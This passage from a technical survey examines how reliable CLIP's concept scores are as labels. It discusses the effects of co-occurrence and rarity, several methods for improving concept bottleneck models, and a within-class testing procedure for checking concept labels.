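$$

Suppose "yellow" is in 2% of 400 million captions and "crown" is in 0.1%. If the words were independent, they would occur together in about 0.002% of captions, or 8,000. If they occur together in only 800, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3. PMI is low for an unusual pairing even when both words are common.

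Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images that each combine an ImageNet object with something else, then tested whether a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M could identify the object. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher on the 5% of images with the most usual pairings than on the 5% with the least usual. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict. Each answer is either right or wrong, so a correlation this high must come from averages over groups of images. A much larger encoder only narrowed the accuracy gap from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

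Qu and Xie still found a gap of 10 points, with a correlation of 0.75, when they pasted small pictures of other things onto real ImageNet photographs. The image generator might have drawn unusual combinations badly, but pasting leaves the object itself unchanged unless the pasted picture covers it.

It is less clear whether unusual pairings hurt CLIP or usual ones help it. For example, a dustpan in the picture is a good hint that the long object next to it is a broom. If usual pairings help, concept labels would be less reliable, because the score for one thing would partly reflect the presence of its usual companion. A related result supports this possibility. LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image features, tended to answer "yes" to questions about things that often occur together, whatever the picture showed.

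CLIP can sometimes handle combinations of objects that never occur together in its training data. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests CLIP on such combinations when the objects do occur separately, and finds that the frequency of the individual objects predicts performance.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns objects. Qu and Xie's images paired an object with a second concept, which could be any word that a picture can show, but the model only had to name the object. Bader and colleagues tested unusual attributes directly with edited images of birds, but without counts from the training data, nobody can say how many of the encoders' errors are due to rarity. Applying the loss of 6 points per tenfold step to "red wing" would therefore be a guess. Accuracy on "red wing" probably depends on how many training pairs both show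 a red wing and mention it, which none of these studies counted.

### Newer training sets and specialist vocabularies

Better training data has helped with rare objects. Udandarao and colleagues built a test set called *Let It Wag!* from 290 of their rarest concepts, with 130,000 images from the web, and tried 40 models on it. Some of the results:

| Training set | Encoder | ImageNet | *Let It Wag!* |
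|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original set | ViT-B/16 | 68.3% | 37.9% |
| WebLI (Google) | ViT-B/16 | 78.5% | 54.6% |
| DataComp-DFN | ViT-B/16 | 76.2% | 56.6% |
| DataComp-DFN | ViT-H/14 | 83.4% | 71.9% |

Among the three encoders with the same architecture, those trained on the newer training sets score 8 to 10 points higher on ImageNet and 17 to 19 points higher on the rare concepts. Rarity is not the only reason for the gap between the two benchmarks, because *Let It Wag!* also contains many similar species and aircraft. The comparison also predates SigLIP 2. Bader and colleagues found that SigLIP 2 did worse than SigLIP on unusual attributes, so the progress may not carry over to parts and colours.

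Balancing the data by capping the number of pairs for each search term also has limits, because a cap removes surplus pictures of common things but can't add pictures of rare ones, such as the tailed frog. MetaCLIP used such a cap, as OpenAI had, and Parashar and colleagues found that over half of the terms in the resulting data had fewer than 50 pairs.

A concept's frequency in the training data matters most for specialist vocabularies. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on at least 400 million image-text pairs were fairly robust to differences in frequency on most datasets, but less so on CUB, Flowers and EuroSAT. They suggest that images like those in these three datasets are rare on the web and differ too much from other images for the model to learn about them indirectly.

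The remedy may differ between these fields. On EuroSAT, Parashar and colleagues' encoder got 28.6% with bare class names, 36.6% with "a photo of" added, 51.5% with OpenAI's hand-written templates, and 57.5% after they also switched to common synonyms. Changing only the wording doubled the accuracy, so the text caused much of the original failure. On CUB, common synonyms made almost no difference, which suggests that the birds themselves are hard to tell apart. In medicine, Selvaraj and colleagues' test on white blood cells showed that even pretraining on pathology images did not make attribute labels reliable.

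### Checking a rare concept

A rough count of how often a concept appears in captions is an easy first check. Many training sets are closed, but Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies in four public sets correlate at 0.63 to 0.97, so a search of LAION's captions is a fair guide to other web collections. Reading a few dozen of the matching captions helps show whether they use the word in the intended sense. If most captions with "crown" are about royalty, the count is a poor estimate of how often captions describe a bird's crown.

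A user can score the same images with several wordings of a concept. If the ranking of the images changes a lot between "rufous wing" and "reddish-brown wing", at least one of the phrases is unreliable, and the user can find out which by checking the rankings against a few labelled images. If all the wordings do badly, the problem is more likely in the images or in how CLIP connects colours to parts.

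The labelled pictures should include the concepts most similar to the one being tested. Wen and colleagues found that the classes on which models trained on small datasets fail are hard to separate from most other classes, while models trained on 400 million pairs or more mainly confuse a class with a few very similar ones. A model could therefore distinguish "night snake" from cars and dogs but still confuse it with similar snakes. For an attribute, the pictures should also include objects that don't usually have it, so that the test covers unusual pairings.

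Positive labels can also be mostly wrong when a concept is rare in the user's own collection, even if CLIP recognises it well. Suppose 100 of 100,000 photographs show a yellow crown, and a similarity cut-off accepts 90 of them and 5% of the rest. That adds 4,995 wrong photographs, so fewer than 2% of the positive labels are right. A person could still check those 5,085 photographs far faster than all 100,000, but a classifier trained on the unchecked labels would learn from mostly wrong positive examples.

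## Ways to make the labels more dependable

Researchers have tried to make CLIP's labels more reliable by adding human labels, tying each score to a region of the image, using a different labeller, or retraining the encoder. They evaluate many of these methods mainly by class accuracy, which is weak evidence that the labels are correct. Agreement with human labels is better evidence, and it is better still to show that a concept's score separates photographs that show the concept from photographs of the same class that don't.

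### A few human labels

Selvaraj and colleagues keep CLIP's scores and add a learned correction. Their contrastive semi-supervised method (CSS) computes all the concept scores of an image as

$$
C=\mathbf{x}T^{\top}+\text{LN}(\bar{\mathbf{p}})\,W
$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is CLIP's image vector, and the rows of $T$ are the concepts' text vectors. The correction uses $\bar{\mathbf{p}}$, the average of the image's patch vectors, rescaled by layer normalisation (LN). With 312 bird attributes, the learned matrix $W$ has about 240,000 entries. Training leaves the encoders unchanged.

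Each training batch contains $n$ pairs of photographs. The two photographs in a pair show the same class, and different pairs show different classes. The loss is $L=L_{\text{contrast}}+L_{\text{class}}+L_{\text{concept}}$. The middle term is the usual cross-entropy for predicting the class, and the other two are

$$
L_{\text{contrast}}=-\frac1n\sum_{(i,j)}\log\frac{e^{\cos(C_i,C_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{m\ne i}e^{\cos(C_i,C_m)/\tau}},\qquad
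L_{\text{concept}}=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{l\ \text{labelled}}\gamma\,\big|\text{softmax}(C_l)-\text{softmax}(G_l)\big|
$$

The contrastive term compares the whole lists of concept scores for a pair of photographs, $i$ and $j$. The concept term applies only to photographs with human labels $G_l$, and $\gamma$ sets its strength.

| Dataset | Labelled images per class | Share of all labels | Concept accuracy, CLIP → CSS | Class accuracy, CLIP → CSS |
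|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 9 | 30% | 24.43% → 63.53% | 75.84% → 81.45% |
| RIVAL | 8 | 0.1% | 58.85% → 77.48% | 95.63% → 98.47% |
| AwA2 | 10 | 1.4% | 49.02% → 81.13% | 90.14% → 93.2% |

Nine photographs for each of CUB's 200 species make 1,800 photographs. At 28 questions each, they require about 50,000 answers, compared with 330,000 for the whole dataset. Collecting 50,000 answers is still a lot of work for someone starting a new collection.

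Part of the 39-point gain may come from learning which attributes are common, rather than from seeing the birds better. If the labels are zeros and ones, the concept term reaches zero when every present concept scores exactly 1 higher than every absent one. That puts all the phrases on a common scale, which CLIP's own training never does. A correction could reduce the concept term partly by raising the scores of common attributes on every photograph. After training, the top phrases for individual birds included "a perching-like body shape", "bill length shorter than head" and a black eye, which fit many songbirds. Selvaraj and colleagues don't report how well a labeller would do by giving every bird the same list of common attributes, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the picture.

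The contrastive term also rewards the species shortcut. Suppose one photograph of a species shows a black head, a red wing and a long tail, and another shows the same head and wing but hides the tail. The correct scores are (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), which have a cosine of 0.82. If the model scores the hidden tail as present, the cosine rises to 1 and the loss falls. The loss also falls if the model gives a male and a female of the same species matching scores when their plumage differs. The term also pushes the scores of different species apart, even when the species look alike. California Gulls and Western Gulls have very similar human labels on average, but the loss falls if their concept scores differ.

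Human labels for individual photographs help keep the concept scores from describing the species instead of the photograph, but in CUB they cover only 30% of the training images. On the test images, the average spread of concept scores within a species fell from 0.19 to 0.08, while the distance between species rose from 3.28 to 7.04. Selvaraj and colleagues count both changes as improvements. We would also expect both if the scores had come to describe the species, although a change in the scale of the scores could explain some of the difference.

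They say little work has examined whether such models use the right part of the image. Until someone tests this, it is safer to train the correction with the concept term alone, or to pair photographs of different species that share a labelled attribute, though both would need new experiments. A fine-tuned LaBo had lower concept accuracy, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contrastive term, because the two models also train different layers.

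### Separating the object from its context

CHILI, the method of Kazmierczak and colleagues, is meant to reduce how much a CLIP score depends on context rather than on the concept itself. It first splits the score by layer, attention head and image patch, which gives each head its own heat map for a phrase. It then estimates how well each head's maps match the concept's location, and gives less weight to heads whose maps usually miss it.

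The first step is to smooth each map $A_{l,h}$ with a median filter $f_m$, which replaces every value by the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. This removes isolated spikes, which often come from tokens that store information about the whole image. CHILI then marks the patches that are above the map's average and compares them with a mask $G$ that outlines the concept. Their overlap is the intersection over union (IoU), the area in both regions divided by the area in either. Averaged over a set of images with masks, this gives the head's weight:

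$$
w_{l,h}=\mathbb{E}\big[1-e^{-\alpha\,\text{IoU}}\big],\qquad
S^{\text{object}}=\sum_{l,h}\sum_i w_{l,h}\,f_m(A_{l,h})_i
$$

With $\alpha$ at 5 (an invented value), a head with a constant overlap of 0.30 would get a weight of 0.78, and one with an overlap of 0.05 would get 0.22. The rest of each smoothed map, weighted by $1-w_{l,h}$, goes into a context score. CLIP doesn't need retraining, but someone has to supply masks. Kazmierczak and colleagues use a mask of one randomly chosen visible concept per training image. Far fewer masks might be enough, since a ViT-B/16 encoder has only 144 heads to weight.

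CHILI improves the heat maps modestly. On ImageNet, it raises IoU from 57.1% to 60.2% for whole objects and from 46.2% to 47.7% for their parts, and it raises pixel accuracy for parts from 70.9% to 71.8%. The table gives the more important result, the new score's AUROC for separating images of one class in which a part is visible from those in which it isn't. It also includes locate-then-correct, another method that adjusts attention heads.

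| Score | MonumAI | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own score | 0.550 | 0.495 | 0.485 |
| Locate-then-correct | 0.555 | 0.566 | 0.532 |
| CHILI | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.533 |

On CUB, CHILI ranks the right photograph higher 53% of the time, which is still close to guessing. The CUB test uses unchecked detector boxes, which may hide some of the improvement, but the ImageNet figure is also far from dependable.

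CHILI's design helps to explain this, because each head has one weight for all concepts and images, and CHILI keeps the whole smoothed map of any head it relies on. A head that usually covers the bird overlaps somewhat with the wing, tail and crown, so it keeps a reasonable weight for all of them. CHILI can therefore reduce the influence of heads that respond to water or sky, but it cannot directly stop a score for "long tail" from depending on the bird's head.

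Replacing CLIP's scores with $S^{\text{object}}$ in a CBM lowers accuracy only slightly, from 65.05% to 64.90% on CUB and from 73.55% to 72.80% on ImageNet. Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that signals from the object dominate on CUB. That is plausible, but a score that still identifies the species would give the same result.

### Scoring regions one at a time

A more direct way to keep other parts out of a score is to give CLIP only one region. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, build a CBM called SEG-MIL-CBM on this idea. It prepares each image in four steps:

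1. CLIP scores the whole image against the vocabulary and keeps the highest-scoring concepts.
2. The detector Grounding DINO draws boxes for those concepts.
3. SAM, a model that outlines objects, turns each box into a mask.
4. CLIP scores each masked region against the full vocabulary.

A trainable network then learns concept scores $\mathbf{z}_i$ for each region $i$, with a loss that keeps them close in direction to CLIP's scores for that region. The score of class $y$ is a weighted sum over the regions,

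$$
\ell_y=\sum_i \alpha_{i,y}\,(\mathbf{w}_y\cdot\mathbf{z}_i+b_y)
$$

where the attention weights $\alpha_{i,y}$ sum to 1. The model can also rescale regions by size. A user can read off how much each region and each concept added to the prediction.

A mask that keeps only the wing removes a bird's red head from the picture, so it should help when CLIP assigns a colour to the wrong part. However, the first step still uses CLIP's score for the whole image. If CLIP gives a red bird with black wings a high score for "red wing", the detector searches for a red wing and may box the whole bird. The detector doesn't search for concepts that CLIP misses at this stage.

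The evidence is best for backgrounds. On Waterbirds, SEG-MIL-CBM classifies 72.0% of images correctly in its worst group (one bird type on one background), compared with 54.6% for the label-free CBM. The regions account for only a small part of this gain. In a separate comparison within the same design, worst-group accuracy was 71.3% with regions and 68.7% with the full image as a single region. Removing the loss that ties the scores to CLIP's concepts made no clear difference (72.0%), so the accuracy is not evidence that the concept names fit.

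Eisenberg and colleagues also compared their model's concepts with CUB's attributes, after matching the free-form phrases to the attribute list. The model's mean average precision, which is higher when the right attributes are ranked first, was 18.4. Random attributes scored 11.2, and a control that took names from the attention weights scored 17.1. Using regions therefore leaves most of the problem with bird attributes unsolved. In a localisation check against the marked body parts, the model scored 56.0%, compared with 55.9% for CLIP's raw region scores, so training added almost nothing to localisation.

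Every new image has to go through three large models, and CLIP has to run once per region because each region needs its own vector. Eisenberg and colleagues store the regions once per dataset, which works for a fixed collection but less well for live use.

*DCBM* (2024) names concepts only after finding them in images. It cuts regions out of training images with segmentation or detection models, groups similar regions into clusters, and uses the centre of each cluster as a concept. It then uses CLIP to find the word that best matches each centre. On ImageNet, it needs 96% fewer images to generate concepts than other methods that derive them from data. A person can look at the regions in a cluster labelled "crimson" and see that they are woodpecker heads, which is harder to discover from a text vector alone.

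This makes wrong names easier to find but doesn't prevent them. In the comparison by Eisenberg and colleagues, *DCBM* with CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder reaches 74.1% to 76.7% accuracy on CUB, depending on the model that cuts out the regions. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors reaches 81.0%. These figures don't measure whether the names are correct.

### One attention pattern per concept

Cutting an image into regions can also break up evidence that belongs together, such as the shape of a long tail against the body. Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, let each concept gather evidence from the whole set of patches instead. Their model, CoAt-CBM, learns a query $\mathbf{q}_i$ for concept $i$ and computes

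$$
\boldsymbol{\alpha}_i=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{K\mathbf{q}_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad \mathbf{e}_i=V^{\top}\boldsymbol{\alpha}_i,\qquad s_i=\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{t}_i)
$$

$K$ and $V$ are learned linear transformations of CLIP's patch vectors and whole-image vector, and $d_k$ is the dimension of the query. Each concept therefore gets its own image vector $\mathbf{e}_i$, so "red wing" and "black head" no longer share one. This removes a limit that the audit by Saralajew and colleagues found harmful.

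The training signal is weaker than the architecture. CoAt-CBM has no human concept labels, so it treats every concept that GPT-3.5 listed for a class as positive for all images of that class. With $P$ as the listed concepts, its contrastive loss is

$$
L_{\text{CCO}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{i\in P}e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i\in P}e^{s_i/\tau}+\sum_{i\notin P}e^{s_i/\tau}}
$$

The model can lower this loss by recognising the species and raising the scores of the concepts listed for it, including parts that are out of view. Raising the score of a single phrase that identifies the species is enough. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and a species has ten listed concepts, with 200 others on the full list. If one listed concept scores 0.9 and everything else scores zero, the loss is only 0.02.

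Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the highest-scoring concepts were relevant to each test image. On CUB, it accepted 72.5% of the concepts from CoAt-CBM, 58.8% from LaBo and 36.1% from plain CLIP. Removing the contrastive loss from CoAt-CBM lowered its figure to 37.6%, while class accuracy fell only from 89.1% to 88.5%. The loss therefore changes which concepts score highest. But GPT-4o can recognise bird species, so it may accept "whitish underparts" for a flycatcher even when the photograph shows only the bird's back. Comparing the attention patterns with the body parts marked in CUB would be a stronger test.

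### Detectors and multimodal language models as labellers

VLG-CBM, a model by Srivastava and colleagues, takes its training labels from the object detector Grounding DINO instead of CLIP. A language model lists concepts for each class, Grounding DINO detects them in the training images, and a box with a high enough confidence score counts as a label. Because each label comes with a box, anyone can check a suspicious one by looking at that part of the image.

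Whether the labels are better depends on the data. Grounding DINO agreed closely with CUB's labels in the test by Debole and colleagues, though the prompts may have helped, but it missed many concepts on the synthetic Elements images. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports class accuracies on CUB of 68.0% for VLG-CBM and 58.6% for the label-free CBM, both with CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder. Jeon and colleagues found with heat maps that a box around the right part during labelling doesn't ensure that the trained model uses that part.

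Zhao and colleagues bring in a multimodal language model earlier in the process. Their method, PS-CBM, gives GPT-4o the name of a class and a few varied example photographs and asks it for concepts, twice per class. For CUB's 200 species, that is 400 requests. Seeing photographs should reduce the number of concepts that no picture can show, such as bird songs. But GPT-4o never labels the individual training images. Image $i$ gets the label for concept $j$ if two conditions hold:

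$$
\text{the concept is assigned to the image's class}\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{t}_j>0.20
$$

The class condition stops "red wing" from being assigned to a crow. Within a species, the label depends only on CLIP's score, which was no better than chance at detecting hidden parts in the tests on CUB. The cut-off is also lenient (Oikarinen and colleagues used 0.26 on CUB for a similar purpose), so many photographs of a species may pass and receive the species label.

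PS-CBM also merges phrases that have almost the same CLIP scores across images. This shortens the list, but on birds it could combine "yellow throat" and "yellow breast", which CLIP tends to score alike. PS-CBM reaches 70.1% class accuracy on CUB, the highest in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, but they don't report how well its concept labels agree with human labels.

Labeling every image with a multimodal model takes much more computation than using CLIP. Asking about each of the 112 usual concepts separately for all 11,788 CUB photographs would take about 1.3 million questions. Combining the 28 attribute groups into one multiple-choice prompt per photograph would reduce that to 11,788 prompts, though long prompts may produce more mistakes. CLIP needs one pass per photograph and one vector per phrase, so adding a concept later takes almost no extra computation. Grounding DINO needs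 at least one pass per photograph, and another each time the concept list changes.

The quality of the labels has not yet been compared fairly, because Debole and colleagues named the species in their questions to LLaVA-Phi3. Before labelling a full collection, it would take little effort to test CLIP, a detector and a current language model on the same 100 carefully labelled photographs.

Reducing leakage is a separate matter and can't make up for bad labels. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a loss that penalises the squared difference between the class information in the predicted concept $\hat c_i$ and in its label $c_i$:

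$$
L_{\text{leak}}=\left[\frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right]^2
$$

$I$ is mutual information and $H(y)$ is the entropy of the class. The paper's model classifies news articles with pictures, and the image part of each concept label is CLIP's own similarity score. If that score already correlates with the class, $I(c_i;y)$ is high, and the loss trains the model to preserve the shortcut. The paper measures concept accuracy against the same labels, so this measure can't reveal the error.

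### Retraining the encoder

Another option is to fine-tune the encoder that produces the scores, using data from the domain where people want to apply it. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*. They trained CLIP for five more epochs on captioned photographs from COCO or Flickr30k, keeping the ordinary contrastive loss. The training fitted on one graphics card with batches of 64 pairs.

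To see which word goes with which part of the image, they needed a method that handles pairs. An ordinary heat map shows which patches matter for the caption as a whole. Moeller and colleagues instead start from a black image $\mathbf{r}_a$ and an empty text $\mathbf{r}_b$, move both step by step towards the real inputs $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, and average how the two encoders' outputs change along the way. The contribution of image feature $i$ together with text feature $j$ is

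$$
A_{ij}=(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{r}_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\Big)(\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{r}_b)_j
$$

where $J^a_{ki}$ is the average rate at which entry $k$ of the image vector changes with feature $i$, and $J^b$ is the same for the text. The contributions add up to approximately the similarity score, provided that the black image and empty text score close to zero. Summing them over the words "surfboard" and over each patch shows where CLIP finds the surfboard.

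The table shows how often the patch with the largest contribution lay inside the box people drew around the named object. Both encoders are ViT-B/16 models.

| Original training set | COCO, before → after | Flickr30k, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 79.0% → 82.9% | 72.1% → 79.0% |
| LAION | 63.3% → 83.2% | 52.0% → 61.8% |

Further training in the right domain improves grounding without bounding boxes or a new loss. The gain varies by object. Before the extra training, an average of 92% of the LAION model's positive contributions for "sheep" fell inside the bounding box, but only 7% did for "snowboard".

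These tests cover whole objects, so they don't show that the same method would work for parts such as wings and bills. Moeller and colleagues sorted the worst remaining errors and found that about half came from scenes where certain objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and offices. The parts of a bird nearly always appear together, so they may be even harder to separate.

It is still worth trying on birds, because it would make the model use finer differences. Random web batches probably contain few captions about birds, but in a batch of 64 bird captions, all 63 wrong captions for each image also describe birds. If the captions name the species, however, the name will often be enough to pick the right one. The captions should therefore describe the visible markings and leave out the name, as the descriptions written for Li and colleagues did.

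Training on better text has had mixed results in direct tests of attributes. Hard negatives improved CLIP's matching of attributes only modestly, and SigLIP 2, which learned to describe image regions, did worse than the original SigLIP on Bader and colleagues' edited bird images. Encoders such as FG-CLIP 2 and FLAIR also aim to match images and text more finely. The edited bird images would test this better than retrieval or ImageNet accuracy, because a model can do well on retrieval and ImageNet by naming the object.

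Replacing an encoder takes little work, because the user only has to recompute the vectors. Retraining one takes more work and requires suitable captions. In either case, the old cut-offs no longer apply, since the new encoder's cosine similarities may lie in a different range.

### A procedure for using CLIP labels now

Someone who has to use CLIP labels today can find most of the bad ones with a modest amount of human labelling. The first step needs no images at all. Sort the vocabulary into kinds, because the kinds fail differently:

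| Kind of concept | Example | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Whole object or its overall colour | "a red bird" | test a few, expect most to pass |
| Colour of one part | "a red wing" | test each one, with the colour elsewhere on the bird |
| Shape, pattern or size of a part | "a hooked bill" | test each one |
| Negation | "no beard" | score "beard" and reverse the label |
| Not visible in a photograph | "a loud, harsh cry" | delete |

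The next step is to label a small sample by hand. For each doubtful concept, the sample should cover about ten classes that normally have it, with five photographs per class that show it and five that don't, for example because the part is hidden or the bird is young or of the other sex. The person labelling should judge only what the photograph shows and be able to answer "can't tell", because someone who knows the species may infer what a hidden wing looks like, just as a model does. One photograph can serve for several concepts.

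Then test presence within each class. For class $k$, let $P_k$ be the photographs that show the concept and $N_k$ those that don't, and let $s_i$ be the concept score of photograph $i$. The share of correctly ordered pairs is

$$
R=\frac{\sum_k\sum_{i\in P_k}\sum_{j\in N_k}\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]}{\sum_k|P_k|\,|N_k|}
$$

$R$ is an AUROC that compares only photographs of the same class, so recognising the species can't raise it. Ten classes, each with five photographs that show the concept and five that don't, give 250 pairs. With a sample of this size, a useless score would give an $R$ between about 0.38 and 0.62 95% of the time, so an $R$ below 0.62 is no evidence that the score responds to the concept. Among 112 concepts with useless scores, about three would still exceed 0.62 by chance, so concepts just above that value are worth retesting on new photographs.

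$R$ alone is not enough to check a label for the colour of a part. A photograph that hides a red wing also contains less red, so a score that responds to red anywhere on the bird could pass. Adding photographs of birds that are red elsewhere but have a wing of another colour tests whether the score separates them from equally red birds with red wings. These comparisons have to cross species or use edited images in which only the wing changes.

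The results suggest what to do with each concept:

- If $R$ is above about 0.8 and the concept passes the colour check, keep it. Set its own cut-off on half of the labelled photographs and measure precision and recall on the other half.
- If $R$ is between about 0.6 and 0.8, use the score to choose which photographs a person should look at, and don't use it as a label.
- If $R$ is near 0.5 but the score separates the classes well, it describes the species. It may still be useful for sorting species, under a name that makes this clear, such as "species with red wings".
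- If the score fails both within and between classes, try another wording once or twice, then drop the concept or relabel it.

The limits of 0.6 and 0.8 are rules of thumb, and medical uses would need stricter ones. A concept that appears in few photographs also needs a higher cut-off, because even a low false-positive rate can produce more false positives than true ones.

A detector or a multimodal language model is worth trying before people relabel everything by hand, as long as the prompt leaves out the class. Either one needs to be tested on the same labelled sample first. If several labellers are compared, the final check needs photographs that weren't used to choose between them, because the one that does best on 100 photographs will usually score higher on those than on the rest of the collection.
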